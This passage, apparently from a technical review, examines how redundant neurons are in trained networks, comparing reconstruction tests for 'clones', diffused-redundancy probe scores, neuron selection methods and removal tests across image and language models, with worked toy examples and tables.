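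The same calculation gives a residual correlation of 1/(k + 1 + v) for any number of copies k and any noise variance v. With five copies, raising the noise variance from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the correlation only from 0.16 to 0.15, but it lowers R² from 0.89 to 0.61. The residual correlation therefore depends mainly on how many copies the subset contains, while R² depends mainly on how noisy they are.

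Private noise limits R² to 0.91 in this layer, so a threshold of 0.95 would reveal no clones, even though thirty neurons carry each signal. The point at which R² stops rising as the subset grows is a better guide to the critical size than any fixed threshold.

The table also assumes that the subset contains at least some copies of the signal. A random subset of five neurons misses one of the two signals in about 5 per cent of draws. About 26 of 500 draws would therefore leave thirty neurons completely unpredictable, yet the average over all draws would still look good. With ten neurons this almost never happens. Whether the critical size is five or ten depends on how many failures we accept, so we should report the worst draws along with the average.

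R² and the average correlation, as Doimo and colleagues define them, are flawed because they cover all W neurons, including those in the subset, which the map reproduces almost perfectly. If we keep 256 of 512 independent neurons with equal variance, R² is already 0.5. The average correlation shrinks for the same reason. If we keep twenty copies of each signal in the toy layer, the residuals of the twenty left-out neurons have an average correlation of 0.02, but averaging the same correlations over every pair in the layer lowers this to 0.002.

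This flaw is too small to explain the results at the critical sizes. When the subset contains 100 of the 512 neurons, reproducing those 100 perfectly adds only about 0.2 to R², and 65 per cent of all pairs consist of two left-out neurons. But anyone repeating the test should average over the left-out neurons only, and should fit the map on one half of the inputs and evaluate it on the other.

### Critical sizes and numbers of clones

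Doimo's thesis gives the number of clones in a layer as the layer's width divided by the critical size. The table combines the figures from the paper and the thesis. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the activations lie.

| Network and task | Width of last hidden layer | Critical size | Clones | Intrinsic dimension |
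|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, odd or even digits | 512 | about 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Wide-ResNet-28, CIFAR10 | 512 | about 100 (appendix: 64) | 5 (8) | 12 |
| Wide-ResNet-28, CIFAR100 | 1,024 | about 200 (appendix: 128) | 5 (8) | 14 |
| DenseNet40, CIFAR10 | 1,408 | about 350 (appendix: 170 to 250) | 4 (6 to 8) | – |
| DenseNet40 with a narrow last layer, CIFAR10 | 128 | 16 | 8 | – |

The appendix gives smaller subset sizes than the main text for the same networks, probably because the training error approaches zero gradually. On CIFAR10, random subsets of 64 neurons levelled off at a training error of about 0.5 per cent, while subsets of 128 reached zero. The layer has eight clones if 0.5 per cent counts as interpolation, and about five or fewer if it doesn't. Since almost any random subset of sufficient size can serve as a clone, we can divide the layer into clones in countless ways,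 so the clones aren't separate parts of the layer.

The narrow DenseNet40 shows that the critical size isn't a property of the dataset, so we can't read it as the number of features that CIFAR10 requires. Doimo and colleagues widened all the earlier layers but added a final step that kept the last hidden layer at 128 neurons. Test error still fell roughly as 1/√W, where W is the width of the rest of the network. Random subsets of 16 neurons kept the training error below 0.5 per cent and had an R² of 0.91, while subsets of 32 reached 0.98. The ordinary DenseNet40 needed about 350 neurons for the same ten categories.

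When Doimo and colleagues widened only the last layer of an otherwise narrow Wide-ResNet-28, test error stayed almost constant. A very wide last layer therefore does not guarantee useful redundancy if the layers that feed it are too narrow.

The thesis attributes clones to the layer's low intrinsic dimension. Researchers can estimate this dimension by comparing each row's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the activation table. If the rows are spread evenly over short distances, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest for a quarter of the rows in two dimensions, but for only about one row in 4,000 in twelve dimensions. Doimo argues that the classification task fixes the intrinsic dimension. Adding neurons hardly changes it, so the added neurons must encode the same information.

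This argument doesn't establish that a linear map can rebuild the layer from a subset. Suppose each input is determined by an angle θ, spread evenly around a circle, and sixty neurons output sin θ, sin 2θ, and so on up to sin 60θ. A single coordinate locates every row, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. Yet every pair of neurons is uncorrelated, and no linear map can predict one neuron from the other 59. A layer with a low intrinsic dimension may contain clones, but we still need the reconstruction test to find out whether it does. The measured critical sizes are 8 to 25 times the intrinsic dimensions.

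Doimo and colleagues also compared the critical size with the width at which a network's predictions vary most from one training set to another. This variance peaked at 32 neurons for the CIFAR10 Wide-ResNets, 64 for CIFAR100 and 88 for the DenseNets, and clones appeared at roughly twice those widths. The comparison is only approximate because they measured the variance in networks trained on 10,000 images each, not the full 50,000. A network needs less width to interpolate a smaller training set, so the peak would probably move if they used all the images.

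### When clones form and when they don't

Doimo and colleagues repeated the tests throughout the 200 epochs (passes through the training set) of training. In the 512-neuron CIFAR10 network, the residual correlations fell gradually until about epoch 160, when the full network reached zero training error, and hardly changed after that. The subsets took longer to reach zero training error. At epoch 150, subsets of 64 neurons still had a training error of about 4 per cent, similar to their error on new images. By epoch 180, subsets of 128 and 256 neurons had reached zero.

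During this second phase, the full network's test error fell from 4.8 to 3.9 per cent, according to Doimo's thesis. On CIFAR100, test error also fell, from 19.4 to 17.6 per cent between epochs 150 and 185. The clones may explain the improvement, but so could the falling learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Smaller updates can reduce test error by themselves, and if the schedule ended at zero, the rate dropped from about 0.010 at epoch 160 to 0.002 at epoch 180.

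A network can reach zero training error before its subsets do, so a test run then would underestimate the redundancy that a few more epochs produce. The early epochs also provide a useful baseline, since they show that the low residual correlations weren't there from the start.

When Doimo and colleagues trained the same CIFAR10 network on the same images without weight decay, the residual correlations stayed roughly constant throughout training and were always higher than in the network with weight decay. The subsets' distance from the ensemble's error no longer shrank as 1/√w. DenseNet40 behaved the same way. Width and interpolation were therefore not enough to produce clones here, but two architectures on one dataset don't prove that clones always require weight decay.

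The tests also failed on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Doimo and colleagues widened ResNet50, a standard classifier, until its last hidden layer had 8,192 neurons, four times the usual number. The network still misclassified about 8 per cent of its training images. Its residual correlations didn't fall during training, and even 4,096 neurons couldn't rebuild the layer as well as the clones did in the CIFAR networks. The subsets' excess error fell more steeply than 1/√w, as it does below the critical size in the other networks.

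Doimo and colleagues conclude that clones appear only in networks that interpolate. The ImageNet result fits this conclusion but doesn't isolate the cause. ResNet50 had to separate a hundred times as many categories as the CIFAR10 networks, and its weight decay was weaker (4 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁴). The weak weight decay might have prevented clones even if the network had fitted every image. To separate the two explanations, we would need to vary the weight decay on ImageNet, or train on a subset of ImageNet small enough for the network to interpolate.

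The study appeared at NeurIPS 2022, and the journal version, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2023), draws the same conclusions. Doimo's thesis is dated November 2022, with acknowledgements dated October 2025. It describes the same experiments, with more detail on the training phases and the argument from intrinsic dimension. Agreement among these texts therefore isn't independent confirmation.

### What the exponent can show

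Doimo and colleagues also take the rate at which the excess error falls as evidence of clones. It falls as 1/√W for complete networks and as 1/√w for subsets. The error in an average of independent measurements shrinks at the same rate as more measurements are added, so they suggest that each clone acts like another measurement of the same features.

But their curves show the share of wrong answers, not the noise in the network's output. In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) worked out how the two should be related. When a network chooses between two categories by the sign of its output, training it from different random starts gives slightly different outputs, and each difference shifts the boundary between the categories. Only examples between the average boundary and the shifted one change category. The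 boundary shifts in either direction equally often, so any effect on the share of wrong answers that is proportional to the shift cancels on average, leaving an effect proportional to the square of the shift.

They tested this on the parity of MNIST digits by averaging the outputs of n networks. Averaging should divide the squared shift by n, and the excess test error did fall as 1/n. They also argue that the typical fluctuation of a single network's output falls as 1/√W, so the excess error should fall as 1/W. The measured decline was somewhat slower, with a fitted exponent of about −0.84.

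If a layer contains W/w* independent clones, where w* is the critical size, the noise in its output should fall as 1/√W and the excess error as 1/W. Doimo and colleagues observed a slower decline in the error, with an exponent of −1/2, so this exponent is not straightforward evidence of independent clones.

Independent copies can nevertheless produce either exponent, depending on the labels. Suppose s and the noise in the toy layer follow normal distributions, and the readout predicts the label from the sign of the average of the copies of s. In one task, the label is the sign of s. In the other, it is the sign of the sum of s and an unpredictable disturbance with variance 1, so the readout would get a quarter of the labels wrong even with unlimited copies. The table gives the errors beyond those the readout would make with unlimited copies.

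| Copies of s | Excess error when the label is the sign of s | Excess error when the label includes a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 points | 1.45 points |
| 4 | 5.0 points | 0.39 points |
| 16 | 2.5 points | 0.10 points |

Quadrupling the number of copies halves the excess error in the first task, an exponent of −1/2, and divides it by almost four in the second, an exponent of about −1. The copies and their noise are the same in both tasks, but the labels behave differently near the boundary. In the first task the label changes abruptly at zero, so every example that the noise pushes across becomes an error. In the second, both labels are almost equally likely near the boundary, so pushing an example across adds very little error. Geiger and colleagues' argument assumes that the probability of each label changes smoothly with the input, as in the second task.

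Sharp category boundaries could therefore reconcile the exponent of −1/2 with independent clones. They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both groups used the parity of MNIST digits and still reported different exponents. Doimo and colleagues suggest that weight decay may explain the difference, since the earlier networks were trained without it. According to Doimo's thesis, those networks were also trained without momentum (which smooths weight updates) or data augmentation (which uses altered copies of training images).

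Feature learning is unlikely to explain the difference, although Doimo and colleagues also stress that their networks learn features, whereas much of the theory describes lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) trained groups of 10 to 20 networks in each regime and found that the output variance fell as 1/W in both. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020) likewise reports that the added test error is proportional to the square of the output fluctuations in both regimes.

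The estimated exponent also depends on the choice of reference error. The three widest DenseNet40 networks, with 352, 704 and 1,408 neurons, have test errors of 4.9, 4.3 and 4.0 per cent. Subtracting a reference of 3.7 per cent leaves 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3, which halve each time the width doubles, so the exponent is −1. Subtracting 3.1 per cent leaves 1.8, 1.2 and 0.9, and the average exponent is −1/2. Doimo and colleagues measured their reference with an ensemble, which is better practice than fitting it. But an ensemble also averages away differences between random starts that would persist in a single network of unlimited width. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues allow for such differences, though they consider them negligible in their own experiments. If they aren't negligible here, the ensemble's error is too low a reference, and the estimated exponent will be too close to zero.

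A random subset also rarely contains each signal in the right proportion. Suppose the toy readout should output s + t, and we keep ten neurons and rescale their total to make up for the silenced ones. If seven of them copy s and three copy t, the output gives s too much weight and t too little. Over many draws of ten, this imbalance adds an average squared error of 0.17, compared with 0.04 from the neurons' private noise. Both contributions shrink roughly as 1/w while the subset is a small part of the layer, so a subset's error can follow the expected curve even if the copies are exact and have no noise to average.

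Error can fall as width grows even if no neurons are copies of each other. In lazy training, where neurons hardly learn new features, the output still varies less from one network to another as width grows. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues found that averaging 20 networks removed nearly all the benefit of further width on MNIST. On CIFAR10, an ensemble of 20 convolutional networks with 64 kernels in each layer reached about 80.7 per cent accuracy, compared with about 77.5 per cent for the widest single networks. These results suggest that width helped by making the output depend less on the random start. The exponent alone can support that conclusion, but it can't distinguish a layer that averages copies of learned features from one that averages many different random features.

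## Retraining the readout on part of a pretrained model

To rule out the old readout as the cause of a failed silencing test, we can freeze the network and train a new readout on the neurons that were not silenced. We can also train the new readout on a different task to measure redundancy for tasks the network was never trained on.

### Training a probe on a random subset

A linear probe is a new linear readout that we train on frozen activations. The test takes four steps:

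1. Take a network that has already learned one task, such as classifying ImageNet photographs, and freeze all its weights.
2. Draw w neurons at random from the layer under study, and record their activations on the training examples of the chosen task.
3. Train one probe on those w activations and another on the complete layer.
4. Compare the accuracy of the two probes on held-out examples, then repeat with other draws and other values of w.

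A small adjustment to the readout can make a large difference to accuracy. In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 30 hidden neurons to separate two kinds of synthetic signal. Removing some of the neurons shifted the network's output, so almost every example of one class fell on the wrong side of the decision threshold, and accuracy was close to 50 per cent. They corrected this by refitting only the constant that the readout adds to its total. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly advises fitting a new probe after deleting one direction from a network's activations. The old probe's accuracy can't show whether the information is gone, because a new probe may still find it.

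But a new probe can also use information that the old readout ignored. Passing the test therefore shows that the subset contains the information, but not that the original network could make its own predictions from that subset.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, ran this test on 30 pretrained image models, mostly using the last hidden layer. They trained probes for CIFAR10, CIFAR100, Flowers (102 kinds of flower) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog). They call redundancy "diffused" when many random subsets of a layer's neurons do about as well as the full layer.

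### The diffused-redundancy measure

Nanda and colleagues measure diffused redundancy (DR) as

DR = 1 − f/W

where f is the smallest subset size that keeps a chosen share δ of the full layer's accuracy. To check whether a size qualifies, we divide each subset's accuracy by the full layer's accuracy and average the results over random draws. If δ is 0.9 and 205 of 2,048 neurons are enough, the score is 1 − 205/2,048, or 0.90. We could then discard a random 90 per cent of the layer and keep 90 per cent of its accuracy.

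Nobody can test every subset, so Nanda and colleagues tested five random subsets at each of a few sizes. The table gives their scores for six models trained on ImageNet, with δ = 0.9. The numbers in brackets are the approximate number of neurons needed, calculated from the score and the width. The two ViT models are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

| Model | Width | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Flowers | Pets |
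|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 (115) | 0.50 (192) | 0.50 (192) | 0.80 (77) |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 0.70 (115) | 0.50 (192) | 0.50 (192) | 0.70 (115) |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 (102) | 0.50 (256) | 0.50 (256) | 0.90 (51) |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 (205) | 0.50 (1,024) | 0.20 (1,638) | 0.90 (205) |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 0.95 (102) | 0.80 (410) | 0.50 (1,024) | 0.95 (102) |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 (205) | 0.80 (819) | 0.80 (819) | 0.95 (205) |

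On CIFAR10 the scores range from 0.70 to 0.95, but every model needs between about 100 and 205 neurons. Much of the difference in score therefore reflects the layer's width, so we should report the number of neurons along with the score. The numbers are rough because the grid had so few sizes. A score of 0.20, for example, shows only that 80 per cent of the neurons were enough and that the next smaller size on the grid was not.

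The same layer can also be highly redundant for one task and barely redundant for another. ResNet50's redundancy score is 0.90 on CIFAR10 but only 0.20 on Flowers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more categories need more neurons. This can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR100 has almost as many categories as Flowers, yet ResNet50's score on it is 0.50.

As in the reconstruction test, averaging over draws can hide complete failures. Suppose the task in the toy layer is to tell whether s is positive, and s and the noise follow normal distributions. A probe on all sixty neurons is right 98.2 per cent of the time. Probes on four random neurons average 90.3 per cent, which is 92 per cent of the full accuracy, so the layer scores 0.93. Yet about one draw in eighteen contains no copy of s, and its probe does no better than chance. Five draws would include such a failure only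 about a quarter of the time.

The measure also counts accuracy that guessing alone would achieve. Suppose a layer has 100 independent neurons, and the label is the sign of their sum plus random noise with the same variance as the sum. A probe on all 100 neurons is right 75 per cent of the time. A probe on 55 randomly chosen neurons is right 67.5 per cent of the time, which is 90 per cent of the full probe's accuracy, so the layer scores 0.45 even though its neurons share no information. The distortion is smaller in the four image tasks, where guessing would rarely succeed, but we can avoid it altogether by subtracting the accuracy of guessing from both probes' accuracies before dividing.

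A tolerance of 10 per cent can also conceal the loss of a whole category. If a subset of neurons misclassified every CIFAR10 photograph of ships but matched the full layer on the other nine categories, it would keep about 90 per cent of the accuracy and pass. Nanda and colleagues found a milder form of this. As they removed neurons, accuracy became more uneven across categories, as measured by the Gini index. A few categories accounted for most of the loss, and the predictions became more alike. We should therefore report the accuracy of each category as well as the average.

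### Comparing part of a layer with the whole

Nanda and colleagues also compared subsets with the full layer without training a probe, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This measure is high when pairs of inputs that look similar in one set of neurons also look similar in the other. To compute it for n inputs:

1. Make a table of n rows and n columns from the subset, where each entry is the dot product of two inputs' activations (multiply them neuron by neuron and add up the results).
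2. Make a second table in the same way from the full layer.
3. Centre both tables, so that every row and every column averages zero. Call their entries K_ab and L_ab.
4. Compute CKA = Σ K_ab L_ab / √(Σ K_ab² × Σ L_ab²), where each sum runs over all entries.

The result is the cosine similarity of the two tables and lies between 0 and 1. In the toy layer, a subset with five copies of each signal has a CKA of 0.98 with the whole layer, while a subset with ten copies of s and none of t has a CKA of 0.70.

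Adversarial training uses images with small alterations that push the network towards errors. In a ResNet50 trained this way, a random 10 per cent of the neurons had a CKA above 0.9 with the full layer, and two random subsets of that size had a CKA of about 0.8 with each other. In the ordinary ResNet50, the subsets had to contain 20 per cent of the neurons to reach the same CKA with each other.

These values barely depended on which dataset supplied the images, although probe accuracy did. One likely reason is that CKA gives most weight to the signals with the most variance. In the earlier example of a layer where 98 neurons copy one signal and 2 copy another, a subset that misses the rarer signal has a CKA above 0.999 with the whole layer, but would fail any task that depends on that signal. Nanda and colleagues reasonably treat probe accuracy as the harder test and use it for most of their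 comparisons.

To find out why random subsets work, they trained probes on k random neurons and on the layer's top k principal components. The probes on the components did better when k was below about 20 per cent of the width. Above that, the two performed similarly, and both did much better than probes on the k components with the least variance. A large enough random subset therefore holds nearly as much of the information these tasks require as the top k principal components.

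They also trained probes on k random projections, each a randomly weighted sum of all the neurons. Probes trained on random neurons did significantly better. This is hard to explain if the layer consists only of noisy copies. In the toy layer, ten random projections would recover s and t almost as precisely as ten random neurons, because every projection contains both signals. Either individual neurons carry information that mixing obscures, or the probes learned less well from the mixtures. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because all the probes used the same learning rate and number of epochs.

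### What raises and lowers the score

Width has the clearest effect. Nanda and colleagues tested versions of ResNet50 trained on ImageNet with narrower last hidden layers, and redundancy decreased as the layer shrank. When the layer had only 8 neurons, the probe needed about 90 per cent of them (seven or eight) to come close to the full layer's accuracy.

Adversarial training raised the score on every task, and raised it more when the method limited the total change to an image than when it limited the change to each pixel. Vision transformers trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, also scored higher than those trained on the usual 1,000 categories, though the size of the difference depended on the task.

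Matryoshka representation learning trains the first 8 neurons, the first 16 and so on to work without the rest. This made surprisingly little difference in a ResNet50. Random subsets of its neurons also worked well, and the specially trained subsets did better only when they were very small.

Nanda and colleagues then trained nine more ResNet50 networks. Eight used dropout, which sets random neurons to zero during training, at strengths from 0.1 to 0.8. The ninth used DeCov, a penalty on the covariance between neurons. Neither method changed the score much. Nanda and colleagues had expected both to increase it, because each part of the layer would have to work without the rest. For DeCov, a decrease seems at least as plausible, since copies have high covariance and the penalty should discourage them. Nanda and colleagues tried only one strength of DeCov, which may have been too weak to matter.

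They conjecture that diffused redundancy is inevitable in a wide enough layer. But they didn't vary weight decay, which determined whether clones appeared in the CIFAR10 networks of Doimo and colleagues. And since the score can be well above zero for independent neurons, its persistence under dropout and DeCov doesn't show that copies persist.

### Why ImageNet networks pass one test and fail the other

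The ResNet50 results appear to contradict those of Doimo and colleagues, who found no clones in an ImageNet ResNet50 even after widening its last hidden layer to 8,192 neurons. However, the two studies used different readouts, tasks and standards of success.

The change of task can't be the whole explanation, because small random subsets still did well when Nanda and colleagues trained probes on ImageNet itself and on Places365, a collection of scenes. The old readout can't fully explain the missing clones either, because 4,096 of the 8,192 neurons also failed the reconstruction test, which doesn't use a readout.

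A clone must fit almost every training example, whereas Nanda and colleagues' scores require a subset to reach only 90 per cent of the full layer's accuracy. Their ResNet50 classifies 80.07 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, so a subset could pass with 72.1 per cent, which would raise the error from 19.9 to 27.9 per cent. Doimo and colleagues study how the last few percentage points of error shrink as neurons are added, and an increase of that size would obscure the effect.

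Small subsets may contain everything the layer encodes about the labels, with the reconstruction failing only on variation that doesn't matter for classification. Alternatively, many neurons may share the information behind most predictions, while the information needed for the rest is spread thinly over the layer. The Flowers result favours the second explanation. If ResNet50's layer consisted of clones of 1,024 neurons or fewer, half the layer should have done almost as well as the whole on Flowers, but it fell short of 90 per cent. This isn't conclusive, because a task could depend on details that count as small noise in the reconstruction.

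To decide between the readings, we could test the old readout, a retrained probe and the reconstruction on the same random subsets of neurons from one ImageNet network. We would then raise δ from 0.9 to 0.99 and beyond, using ImageNet labels. If small subsets with retrained probes still passed, the label information would be redundant, and the old readout would explain the silenced network's poor accuracy. If they passed at 0.9 but failed at 0.99, the apparent clash would come from the tolerance. Repeating the experiment on a network that fits all its training images would show whether interpolation changes the answer.

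### Choosing neurons instead of drawing them

A well-chosen subset of neurons can perform as well as the full layer even when the layer has no redundancy. If one neuron carries the label and 59 others output only noise, that neuron alone matches the full layer, but a random pick has only a 1 in 60 chance of selecting it. The other 59 can be removed because they are irrelevant, not because they duplicate information. Comparing chosen and random subsets of the same size therefore shows how concentrated the useful information is.

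In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), the best-known early study of this kind in language models, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues pooled the neurons from all 13 layers of BERT and XLNet, 768 per layer and 9,984 per model. They grouped neurons with correlated activations, kept one at random from each group and trained new classifiers on this smaller set. They could discard 85 per cent of BERT's neurons and 92 per cent of XLNet's without losing average accuracy across their tasks.

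These neurons weren't necessarily close copies, because the grouping threshold allowed a distance (1 minus the absolute correlation) of up to 0.7. Neurons with an absolute correlation of only about 0.3 could therefore be grouped together. Pooling the layers also adds repetition that a single layer wouldn't have. Each transformer block adds its result to the activations it receives, so a neuron tends to resemble the one in the same position a layer earlier.

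Dalvi and colleagues then ranked neurons by their usefulness for each task and looked for the smallest set that kept 97 per cent of the accuracy. BERT needed 750 neurons to divide sentences into phrases, but only 10 to recognise duplicate questions. The second figure may be low partly because, for whole-sentence tasks, they first trained BERT further on the task itself, which can concentrate the answer in a few neurons. They also explicitly count irrelevant neurons as redundant. *Few Dimensions are Enough*, a 2025 study of BERT, has the same limitation. It shows that a well-chosen set of dimensions can match the full set, but leaves open how a typical set would do.

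Mele and colleagues propose a way to choose neurons without labels. They reduce each activation to its sign, so every input produces a pattern of pluses and minuses. Dropping some neurons makes certain patterns indistinguishable. They then spread the combined probability of those patterns evenly over them and measure the distance from the original distribution:

S = Σ p(φ) log(p(φ) / p̄(φ))

Here φ is a pattern over the full layer, p(φ) is its frequency, and p̄(φ) is its frequency after the even spreading. S is called the mapping entropy, and the subset kept is the one of a given size that minimises S.

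The experiments used layers of 30 neurons. In a network that separates the digits 1 and 7, subsets chosen by the method beat most random ones when they kept about 3 to 12 neurons, and the advantage shrank for larger subsets. On the synthetic signals, chosen and random subsets of 22 neurons performed almost the same. The network trained on these signals had also formed two groups of 15 neurons with visibly different input weights. Either group alone could separate the classes, so the two groups were redundant for the task without being copies of each other.

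However, a small mapping entropy S doesn't show that the discarded neurons were redundant. Suppose neurons A and B are each plus or minus equally often and agree on 90 per cent of inputs, while neuron C is an independent coin toss. Dropping B merges patterns with unequal frequencies and gives S = 0.37, while dropping C merges patterns with equal frequencies and gives S = 0. The method would therefore discard C, which is independent of the other two, and keep A and B, which are near-copies.

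Mele and colleagues observed a similar case in a ten-neuron layer that they built from five copies of each of two original neurons. The best pair contained one copy of each original when the copies were exact, but two copies of the same neuron when slight noise reduced the copies' cosine similarity with the original weights to 0.995. In a larger network that had learned to imitate five original neurons with 25 of its own, a selection needed 15 neurons before it represented all five equally. They interpret the increase from 5 to 15 as a measure of how much the copies still differ.

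Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, scores neurons by how the layer's nonlinear function rearranges them. Wang links each neuron to those with the most similar inputs in one graph, and to those with the most similar outputs in another. The method then looks for ways of assigning a number x_i to each neuron i that make this ratio large:

R = Σ a_ij (x_i − x_j)² / Σ b_ij (x_i − x_j)²

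where a_ij and b_ij are the strengths of the links in the input and output graphs. A neuron scores highly if its neighbours in the input graph end up far from it in the output graph. Wang removes the low-scoring neurons in several rounds, recalculating the scores each time, and then trains the smaller network further.

In the one experiment without further training, on a small digit classifier, removing high-scoring groups cost 0.719 percentage points more accuracy than removing low-scoring groups. The difference is statistically clear but small. The compression results, which include further training, vary more:

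| Model and task | Share removed | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, MNIST | 51% of parameters | 94.40% | 95.24% |
| BERT, sentiment | 40% of units | 87.39% | 85.89% |
| BERT, grammatical acceptability (correlation score) | 40% of units | 0.559 | 0.396 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, sentiment | 61% of units | 93.00% | 87.73% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, sentiment | 61% of units | 91.86% | 82.34% |

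The "units" are attention heads and neurons in the feed-forward layers. The slight gain for LeNet may come from extra training, since the original network had only one epoch and the smaller one received another. Wang doesn't compare these results with removing units at random to reach the same size, so they don't show how much the scoring contributed. The score also doesn't directly measure shared information. If every ReLU neuron in a layer is always active, each neuron's output equals its input, so the two graphs are identical and the score can't distinguish copies from unique neurons.

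### Measurements in large language models

Recent work on text encoders comes closest to Nanda and colleagues' experiment. A text encoder turns a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested six encoders on 26 tasks. Removing a random half of the numbers reduced performance by less than 10 per cent in retrieval and classification. That corresponds to a diffused-redundancy score of at least 0.5 at δ = 0.9, similar to many of the image results, which allow equally small losses in performance.

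Some encoders can lose far more of their output and still classify well. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) kept only 8 numbers, or 0.2 per cent, of each embedding from two large encoders, gte-Qwen2 and SFR-2, with little loss in classification. Retrieval suffered more, and an older encoder, E5-large, lost about 13 points when they kept 128 numbers. As with ResNet50, the amount of redundancy depends on the task as well as the model.

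Random removal can lower accuracy, particularly when no new readout is trained. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) examines models that match images with text. Deleting the directions it identified as noise didn't affect ImageNet accuracy, but deleting the same number of random directions usually lowered it, most severely in CLIP ViT-L/14. These directions are combinations of neurons, so the experiment is closer to the random projections than to sampling individual neurons.

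*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) divides the 352,256 feed-forward neurons of Llama2-7B into 5,504 sets of 64, ranked by their importance for language tasks. Probe accuracy fell only gradually as the sets became less important, and even the probe on the least important set beat a random baseline. Many neurons therefore carry some information about each task, but not necessarily the same information.

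*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests substitution more directly, without retraining, on six neurons that help a language model write "an" before a vowel. The researchers silenced the other feed-forward neurons in the six layers involved, except those that are always active, and tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts. Some smaller combinations gave almost the same predictions as all six, and others could replace even the neuron that was strongest on its own. The six contributed unequally, so they were partial substitutes rather than clones. Other groups in the study showed different degrees of redundancy.

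## Removing neurons to separate redundancy from memorisation

Silencing all but a few neurons shows how few of a layer's neurons are enough. We can also start from the complete network, delete more and more of its neurons, and see when its predictions begin to change. Researchers have used this removal test to find surplus neurons and to distinguish networks that memorised their training examples from those that learned a general rule. Both uses need care, because a network can depend on a neuron that is an exact copy of another.

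### Counting changed predictions

Casper and colleagues ran the test in four steps:

1. Record the trained network's prediction for every test example.
2. Set a random share of the activations to zero and leave all the weights alone.
3. Count the predictions that differ from the recorded ones, whether those were right or wrong.
4. Repeat with larger shares, and find the share at which 20 per cent of the predictions have changed.

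They found similar trends with tolerances of up to 50 per cent. They also repeated the procedure with three random draws and kept the one that allowed the most removals, which raises the counts slightly.

Counting changed predictions is stricter than comparing accuracy. Two networks that are each right on 80 per cent of examples can disagree on as many as 40 per cent if they get different examples wrong.

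Suppose s and the noise are normally distributed, and the toy layer's readout averages the thirty copies of s to predict whether s is positive. Deleting 25 copies changes only 4 per cent of the predictions, and deleting 29 changes 10 per cent. Even with a tolerance of 5 per cent, we could remove 26 of the thirty. The same deletions ruined the earlier readout, which had a cut-off at 0.5, because they shrank the average. Shrinking the average does no harm when the cut-off is zero, because it doesn't change the average's sign.

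### Removable neurons and redundant neurons

A neuron is removable if deleting it leaves the outputs almost unchanged. To show that removability differs from redundancy, Casper and colleagues take a narrow network and build networks twice as wide that compute exactly the same function. Let u be the activations in the narrow network's last hidden layer and θ the readout weights, so the output is θ·u.

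| What the wider layer contains | Activations | Outgoing weights | Are the added neurons redundant? | Are they removable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies with zero outgoing weight | u, u | θ, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Unrelated neurons with zero outgoing weight | u, v | θ, 0 | No | Yes |
| Copies with large opposed outgoing weights | u, u | ½(θ + b), ½(θ − b) | Yes | No |

Here v is a list of activations uncorrelated with u and with one another, and b is a large constant.

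For example, suppose a neuron has activation 2 and readout weight 1, and b is 100. Its two copies get readout weights of 50.5 and −49.5, so they contribute 101 and −99, which add up to the correct output of 2. Deleting only the copy with the negative weight changes the output to 101, and deleting only the other copy changes it to −99. Deleting both gives 0, which is far closer to the correct output than either of those values.

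Weight decay makes such an extreme arrangement unlikely, because the squares of these two weights add up to about 5,000, compared with 0.5 if each copy had a weight of 0.5. If it does occur, retraining the readout after removing one copy reveals it, because the new readout can give the remaining copy a weight of 1 and restore the output exactly.

Random deletion is also a poor way to find neurons with no outgoing weight. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons tolerates the random deletion of 30, and we add 100 neurons with zero outgoing weight. Someone who knew which neurons we had added could safely delete all 100. But randomly deleting 60 of the 200 removes about 30 of the original neurons, so the layer still tolerates the loss of only about 30 per cent. For a layer to tolerate a larger share, the useful neurons must share the computation so that those left still produce the same prediction.

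### Growth with width

Casper and colleagues trained each type of network at a quarter, half, one, two and four times its normal width. Inception-v3, an image classifier, was too large for their hardware at the greater widths, so they widened only one of its layers. Accuracy stayed the same or improved as the networks grew.

The gain is the average factor by which a neuron count increases when the width doubles. The share of counted neurons stays constant at a gain of 2 and rises at a higher gain.

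| Network and task | Did removable neurons outgrow the layer? | Did redundant neurons outgrow the layer? |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | Yes, strongly | Yes, slightly |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Yes, strongly | No |
| AlexNet, CIFAR10 | Yes | Yes |
| AlexNet, CIFAR10 images with random labels | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet56, CIFAR10 | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet56, CIFAR10 images with random labels | No | Yes |
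| One hidden layer, synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

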